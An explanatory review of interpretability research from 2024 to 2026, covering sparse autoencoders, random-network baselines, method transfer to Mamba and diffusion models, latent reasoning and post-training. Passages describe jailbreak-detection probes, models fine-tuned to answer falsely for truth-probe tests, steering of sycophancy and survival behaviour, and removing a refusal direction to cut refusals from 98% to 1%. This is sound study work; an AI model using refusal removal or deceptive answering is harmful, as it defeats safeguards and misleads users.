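
Even models that differ only in their random starting weights have few matching units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, trained no new architecture and changed no data. They took five GPT-2 models with different seeds and correlated the units in their feed-forward layers, usually called neurons, over 100 million tokens. High correlations can arise by chance when there are many neurons to choose from, so they subtracted a baseline:

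excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons

They averaged this over the four other models and counted a neuron as universal if the result exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or just over 1%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The neurons that matched were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and tend to remain universal, and that removing them changes a model's predictions much more than removing other neurons does. Two models can hold the same information in different combinations of units, as in the convolutional networks of 2015, so the low percentage of matches does not show that the models hold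 different information.

Networks sometimes also use different steps to solve the same problem. Researchers have studied this in small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a network that in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, so the sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

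*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that use another method. They average the two points on the clock face, which gives a point inside the circle at 210°, halfway between the two angles. Doubling 210° again gives 420°. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the two methods can be told apart by the score they give a possible answer c:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

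Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k sets how fast the angle grows with the number. For 9 and 5, the extra factor in the pizza method is 0.5. For 9 and 3, it is 0 because they lie on opposite sides of the clock, and the midpoint between them is the centre, which has no angle. The networks compensate by using several values of k at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network share a more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers a certain distance apart, and the network combines these partial answers. So the clock result replicates at this abstract level but not at the level of individual steps. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several such levels, from having the same inputs and outputs to having the same specialized parts, and a retest can succeed at one level and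 fail at another.

### Superposition

The low share of interpretable neurons had a possible explanation in superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether this can happen in a very small network. It compresses a list x of n feature values into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

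h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x.

With two features and only one dimension, the network can give one feature the direction +1 and the other −1, with b at zero. If only the first feature is present, x = (1, 0) and h = 1. Then Wᵀh = (1, −1), and ReLU turns the −1 into 0, giving the correct output, (1, 0). The method fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the output is (0, 0).

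Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If two features are each present independently with probability p, superposition gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p. When p is 0.01, superposition reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. When p is 0.8, it raises the error from 0.8 to 1.28, so the network would do better to drop a feature. With more features and dimensions, directions can overlap partly instead of being opposite, and each feature then interferes slightly with several others.

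Most properties of text are rare, so the toy model predicts a lot of superposition in language models, and many neurons with several unrelated meanings. Researchers had already seen such neurons. The team expected this part of the result to carry over to real networks, but was much less certain that the exact arrangement of the directions and the way they form in training would too.

### Sparse autoencoders, from one layer to a production model

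If features are sparse and lie along overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder might recover them. Training typically minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation h, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the cost of using features.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. One of the transformer's neurons was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had one clear meaning, such as Arabic script. Turning up the Arabic feature made the model write Arabic. Features from two transformers also resembled each other more than they resembled the neurons of their own model, which is better evidence for universality than the neuron comparisons.

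However, the number of features depended on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three more specific ones. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model has a certain feature just because they used dictionaries of different sizes.

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and setting that feature to a very high value made the model describe itself as the bridge. Researchers had moved from a one-layer model to a commercial one in less than a year, and have since used the method on reasoning models.

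It was harder to show that the features were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests in Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on some data sets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), then tested the probes on others. They expected probes that used only a few features to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so do better on new data.

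Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team then gave this research a lower priority.

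The features did help the team find misleading differences in formatting between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such problems. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

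These tests all started with a property that the researchers could name and label, which favours probes. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can find properties nobody has thought of, and Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. A synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on that use, because autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features used to build the data.

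### Explanations of random networks

An interpretability method should give a different result for a trained network than for one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained autoencoders on the activations. They graded the features with a common automated test, in which one language model describes what activates a feature and a model then uses the description to judge which tokens activated it.

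Features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, probably because text already consists of distinct, rare items and a random network preserves some of this structure. When the researchers kept the trained model but replaced every token's input with fresh noise, scores fell to near chance.

Bricken and colleagues found that the test for checking features clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues still saw lower scores for random networks at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew to 6.9 billion, so the test transferred less well than the method for finding features.

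Random and trained networks did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem affects most interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes repeating each analysis on B randomized copies of the network and computing

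p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early transformer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and that may be enough to judge sentiment. For parts of speech, probes beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. Another probe predicted the location of places from their names. The input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. The trained layers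 improved on this only slightly, but the last layers were clearly better than random ones.

High probe accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compute something. This does not undermine the 2017 sentiment result, because changing that unit also changed the text the network generated.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

A claim that a probing result transfers from one model to another needs a random-network baseline for both models. Suppose a probe reaches 85% accuracy in an old model and 84% in a new one, but probes on versions of both models with random weights reach 83%. The agreement then mostly reflects the texts, and would appear with almost any architecture.

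The choice of which weights to randomize also affects what the test shows. Randomizing every weight tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. To find out whether a late stage of training created a property, researchers need to compare the model with a copy saved before that stage.

Claims about individual parts need further comparisons. Researchers need to know how much models of the old architecture differ among themselves, because if only about 1% of neurons match between two seeds, they cannot attribute a similar level of disagreement to a new architecture. When they remove heads, they should also remove equal numbers of random heads, and separate groups that overlap, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Even then, a large effect does not show that a head is the main cause. In the smallest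 model in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head reduced the copying score by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth reduced it by 2.16.

Several explanations may also fit the same trained network, a problem that random networks cannot rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off B changes nothing, so a researcher might report that A is the circuit. Another might switch off A and report that B is. If they were studying two different models, they could conclude that the circuit had changed even though both models contained both paths. When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output, which shows that both are connected to it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will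 distinguish between the possible explanations.

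## Transformer methods on other architectures, 2024 to 2026

Induction heads and the other circuits in small transformers rely on attention, which lets a model look back at any earlier token. The stored record that attention searches grows with the text. Recurrent models instead summarize what they have read in a state of fixed size, as the 2017 sentiment network did. Two modern recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, match transformers of the same size at predicting text. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models. In simplified form, each number h in its state changes with every token:

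hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here bₜ is new information and aₜ is the share of the old value that the model keeps. If aₜ stayed at 0.9, only 12% of a token's contribution would remain after 20 more tokens. Mamba computes aₜ from the text, so it can keep some information for much longer.

Researchers can test the effect of architecture fairly cleanly by comparing a Mamba model with a transformer of similar size that learned the same task from the same text. If the two models differ more than two training runs of the same architecture do, architecture is the likely cause. In both architectures, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and many interpretability methods use only this vector.

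### Steering, the tuned lens and truth probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, retested three methods developed on transformers. One was contrastive activation addition, which steers a model along the difference between two mean activations. Both means are taken at the answer letters of multiple-choice prompts, one over answers that show a behaviour, such as a survival instinct, and the other over answers that do not. They steered the residual stream and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

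The best-matched pair in the steering tests was Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both were pretrained on the same text, and the researchers fine-tuned both for chat. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so the typical effect was smaller. Steering hardly affected sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or refusal in either model. In a larger pair, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours but more consistently across layers. However, Llama 2 had its own chat training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

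The steering method needed no changes, but recurrence allowed a new version in which Paulo and colleagues computed the same average difference for the recurrent state and added it there. In one example, they subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added the result once, just before RWKV's answer. The answer, a story about dogs, was in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

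The second method, the tuned lens, improves on an older one called the logit lens. A language model turns its last activation into scores for every possible next token by multiplying it by a matrix W. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h of an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there:

logit lens: W × norm(h)

tuned lens: W × norm(Ah + b)

where norm rescales the vector. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the logit lens assumes that earlier layers already use the format that the output step expects. The tuned lens instead learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, which translate that layer's activations so that the resulting prediction comes close to the model's final one.

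Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one of RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. They had expected this because the method depends on layers that add successively to the residual stream, not on attention. In a longer version of their paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), they add that the idea came partly from probes on convolutional image classifiers, which have similar additive layers. They were less sure that the tuned lens would work on the original 2017 transformer, which normalized activations at a different point. The method may therefore carry over more easily to some recurrent models than to some transformers.

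The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. As a result, the lens mostly recovers the input token in early layers. Recurrence did not cause the gap, but a researcher who didn't know about the shared matrix could easily have mistaken it for an effect of architecture.

For the third test, on models that give false answers, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven true-or-false tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard Bob questions. Six kinds of probe averaged AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and 0.52 to 0.75 in BTLM, and the difference-of-means probe did best in both. A detector that flagged unusual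 patterns of probe scores separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions slightly less well in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

A probe that learns without labels also had the same weakness in both models, falling to 0.54 when its training data mixed all the contexts. In all three tests, the methods worked after refitting, and their limits were often similar. But these methods use a model's representations without explaining how the model computes them, and Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits.

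### Features and an induction circuit in Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues looked for circuits and tested whether individual features were universal. They compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to Pythia, a transformer with 160 million. The two models had the same training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after every layer of each model. They then ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

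| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features in Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features in another Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second set of autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |

Most of the mismatch was therefore present even when the researchers retrained only the autoencoders, and changing the architecture added little to the effect of changing the seed. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 would typically match one near Mamba's layer 8.

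These averages probably overstate how much of the interesting content matches. The features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found that random networks also produce many single-token features, but the main comparisons in *Towards Universality* did not include a random network. Mamba also had twice as many candidate features as the second Pythia model, which may have raised its score slightly.

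To find the circuit for induction, Wang and colleagues replaced selected parts of Mamba's computation with values from an altered text and measured how the prediction changed. The state in layer 17 mattered most. In the example "red blue green red", a transformer records at "blue" that it follows "red". Mamba has a small convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. This convolution combines "red" and "blue" and writes them into the state at "green", one token later than in the transformer. The second "red" then retrieves "blue" from the state.

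The researchers do not know why the one-token delay occurs in Mamba, though they saw early signs of it when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. The induction algorithm thus carries over to Mamba, but the pair of attention heads that implements it in transformers does not. The usual induction score cannot detect the algorithm in Mamba because it is calculated from attention weights, which Mamba does not have. The researchers compared the circuits qualitatively and did not measure how similar they are.

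### The report that only 5% of features transfer

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable figure. They compared the same size of Mamba with GPT-2 Small and found an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. They concluded that just 5% of features were transferable between the two architectures, because features that look alike often encode different information.

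The two papers measure different things, so their results do not directly conflict. In *Towards Universality*, two features match if they are active on the same tokens. Such features could still affect later layers differently, so their correlation can be high even if their functional similarity is low. The activation similarity of 0.78 is close to the earlier average of 0.74, although the two scales may not be comparable.

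The 5% figure is also hard to interpret. Mohan and colleagues report it in a short appendix passage, without explaining there how they decided that a feature was transferable. Their autoencoder compressed 768 numbers into 230, whereas the usual kind expands them into a much larger dictionary, so one of its features may combine several that a larger dictionary would separate. Mamba and GPT-2 also had different training data. Mohan and colleagues give no figure for two transformers with different seeds, for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons match even between GPT-2 models that differ only in their seeds, so a low percentage need not come from architecture.

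Mohan and colleagues also compared function directly by disabling the parts of Mamba and GPT-2 that seemed most closely tied to factual knowledge. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse. Perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact in Mamba but fell for seven of them in GPT-2. For capital cities, it rose from 40 to 231 in Mamba and fell from 121 to 79 in GPT-2. They take this as evidence that Mamba stores facts in fewer places. But disabling the right parts should make predictions worse, so the method may have missed where GPT-2 stores these facts.

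For now, *Towards Universality* is the stronger evidence because it matched the models more closely and measured the variation between seeds. It supports the claim that the two architectures represent many of the same simple properties. To test whether they also use those properties in the same way, researchers would need to change matched features in both models and compare the effects on their predictions.

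### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over many steps, often in no fixed order. Each position can use information from both sides. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two ordinary models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

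The method needed two changes. The researchers had to choose whether to train the autoencoder on activations at masked or unmasked positions, and they tried both. To steer the model, they had to add a feature's direction again at every step of filling in the text. A language model could describe and recognize the resulting features, as it can with features from ordinary models.

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts. In ordinary models the loss rises, and a small rise suggests a faithful reconstruction. In the early layers of Dream, a diffusion model, the loss sometimes fell unexpectedly. A fall means that the reconstruction changed the computation, so in diffusion models a fall in loss is not better than no change.

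*DLM-Scope* scored steering by how strongly the text expressed the intended concept, with some weight on fluency. In the deepest layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen −0.02, but Qwen did slightly better in one middle layer. Some of Dream's advantage may come from repeated steering, since *DLM-Scope* steered it at each of 30 steps.

Dream's accuracy on school mathematics problems depended on the order in which it filled in its answers. Accuracy was 8% with a random order but 56% and 59% with two orders that start where the model is most confident. In the two better orders, the features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled. With only three orders compared, this is at most a hint that features could help in choosing an order. This choice does not arise for models that always write from left to right.

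### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Researchers can examine these experts as well as single neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) presents evidence that whole experts specialize in narrow tasks, which would make them easier to interpret than single neurons. The paper also cites toy models from Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which superposition decreased when the router used a smaller share of the experts.

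If this holds in large models, sparse autoencoders may be less necessary there. But it is a new finding about a new component, and does not show whether steering, the tuned lens and truth probes work as well in a mixture-of-experts model as in an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. A comparison like the one between Mamba and BTLM would help to answer this.

### Models that reason in hidden states

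Some experimental models carry out intermediate steps of reasoning in their activations instead of writing them out. This can take less computation, but it removes the chain of thought that people could otherwise read. It therefore matters more for these models than for ordinary reasoning models whether methods such as the logit lens can recover the hidden steps.

One design runs the same layers several times before producing each token. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which repeats a group of four layers and then applies two final layers. They decoded the model's activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the activations through those two final layers.

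In ordinary transformers, the logit lens usually shows a rough guess that gradually improves. In Huginn, the results jumped up and down with each repetition, and the two lenses disagreed. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the fourth layer's output as words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens decoded the same activations as digits. The pattern reversed for the first layer, where the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "clarification". A researcher who used only one lens on one layer could have concluded that Huginn was or was not computing with numbers, depending on which they chose. A tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, might resolve the disagreement, but Lu and colleagues did not train one.

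The researchers then looked for hidden steps, using only the layers that each lens could decode well. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should favour 6 before it favours 7. But across 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final answers rose together. More repetitions also helped little with harder problems. When Huginn had to answer at once, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving. With a written chain of thought, it reached at least 24.9%. The researchers found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but they note that their tools could have missed it.

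Results were better for two other designs, Coconut and CODI, which feed the model's last activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether the models needed these hidden steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost never needed them and usually gave the same answers without them. This casts doubt on earlier claims that the models used the steps to search many paths at once.

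On arithmetic problems the hidden steps did matter. One problem was to find the total time someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The activations decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, the order of a normal written solution. The researchers found a complete known solution among the top ten decoded tokens for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. They found solutions to unrelated problems in 2% to 8% of cases. In these counts, a solution could also use numbers from the question, which three of the four models did not usually store in their hidden steps.

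Dilgren and Wiegreffe also recovered steps without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed a step from the decoded numbers, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as the guess predicted. For Coconut built on GPT-2, this recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The method's success depended on the model, even within one kind of architecture. When they built Coconut on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters instead, the share fell by up to 49 percentage points, but the same change made little difference for CODI.

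Other studies of such models report similar findings. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied the logit lens to CODI-style models and, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, found intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes probes on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering the hidden steps along the probes' directions improved reasoning without further training. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than decoding alone would be.

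This success may come partly from how the models learned. Coconut and CODI train on written solutions and gradually replace or imitate their steps, so the models' hidden steps may stay close to words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning during pretraining. The results for Huginn, which did not learn by replacing written steps, fit that warning, but researchers have not yet run the same tests on both kinds of model.

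## What post-training changes inside a model, 2024 to 2026

Most findings so far come from pretrained models, but most people use models that have also had post-training. A finding could survive post-training because most of the network may stay the same. In 2025, researchers began to check this by counting how many weights change.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published copies of models from before and after reinforcement learning. A weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were in nearly every layer.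 When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only those weights, they got almost the same models.

The source of the training text seems to affect how many weights change more than the algorithm does. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on answers it has just written, which it already considers likely, so small adjustments are enough. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left most of the weights (91.2%) unchanged. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged in one model.

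In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected to the fixed cutoff. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the value. Under the fixed cutoff, a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. With a cutoff that scales with the weight, the difference between the two kinds of training remained, but the share of weights counted as unchanged after reinforcement learning fell to as low as 36%.

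| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Supervised, on outputs of DeepSeek R1 | 2.8% |
| The distilled model from the row above | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
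| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |

Rounding explains much of the apparent sparsity of weight updates in reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small steps can add up, but it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the value the model uses. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

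Which weights change depends on more than rounding. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same distilled model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of separately trained models are nearly perpendicular. Two runs can therefore change many of the same weights in unrelated ways.

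A small number of changed weights is weak evidence that earlier findings still hold. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of R1-Zero's weights stayed the same, but its accuracy on AIME problems rose about fivefold.

### New abilities or existing ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has, the features and circuits behind those abilities should still be there afterwards. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

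pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model scores 99% and the trained model 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better on one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses could explain the mathematics results, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems,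 at least one solution had valid reasoning. They concluded that the base model's abilities limited those of the trained model. Distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not, because they had learned from a stronger teacher.

Other experiments tried to reproduce the gains without training the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers also had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts per problem,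 the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

The 4% figure understates the change, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes next, and answers became nearly twice as long. The trained model also had to read the whole text to supply the right token. When the researchers used the base model's own first choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect from openings, where two fixed tokens brought a base model close to its trained counterpart. In the AIME experiment, adding a second token to "Alright" did not help.

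Some of the measured gain from reinforcement learning has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a small Qwen2.5 chat model and from 12 later stages of its reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Most of the features that grew stronger represented formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under a strict grader that required the correct answer format, but much less under a lenient one that ignored format. Strengthening the same features in the model before reinforcement learning gave 19.2% under the strict grader. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy under the lenient grader also rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve reasoning.

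The best evidence for new abilities comes from a task designed to be unfamiliar. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. A Qwen3 chat model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because the model never solved a problem and so received no reward. The researchers then tried giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind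 of solution.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to connect the two sets of results. Reinforcement learning may make a model more reliable at steps it can already do, until it can complete chains of steps that were previously out of reach. A model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right 30% of the time completes about six in a million attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that fit this account, in which reinforcement learning extended what models could do only if earlier training had taught them the basic skills.

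Whether post-training has given a model a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. About two thirds of the mathematics and programming studies that Zhang, Geng and colleagues surveyed in 2025 mainly reported the weaker effect, better accuracy on one attempt. About one third reported solving more problems over many attempts. The training recipe therefore matters when retesting an older finding, because a short run on familiar mathematics is less likely to have created new mechanisms than a long run on a task the model could not do before.

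### What carries over from base models to chat models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly compared the internals of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished chat model. They repeated most of the tests on Mistral models. None of these were reasoning models.

They first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one layer and token with the activation from the matching true statement about Paris. If the model then leaned towards "true", that location carried relevant information. They repeated this at every location to map which ones mattered. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and chat Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The researchers had set all values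 in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so these correlations mostly reflect agreement about the few most important locations.

The stored information had changed somewhat, though its location had not. Activations from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

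The truthfulness direction carried over almost perfectly from the base model to the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues fitted it as a difference of means on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table compares how well the base model's directions and the chat model's own directions worked in the chat model. A steering effect of 1 would mean the model switched completely to the opposite answer.

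| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own | Steering effect, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
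| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

This result is stronger than those of most retests because the old direction worked without refitting. However, the statements were short and simple, and the model only had to answer "true" or "false", so the result does not show that the direction would detect a false claim in the middle of a long argument.

Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction did not transfer from the base model to the chat model. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. This is probably because chat training teaches refusal, whereas the model has already learned to tell true statements from false ones by predicting text.

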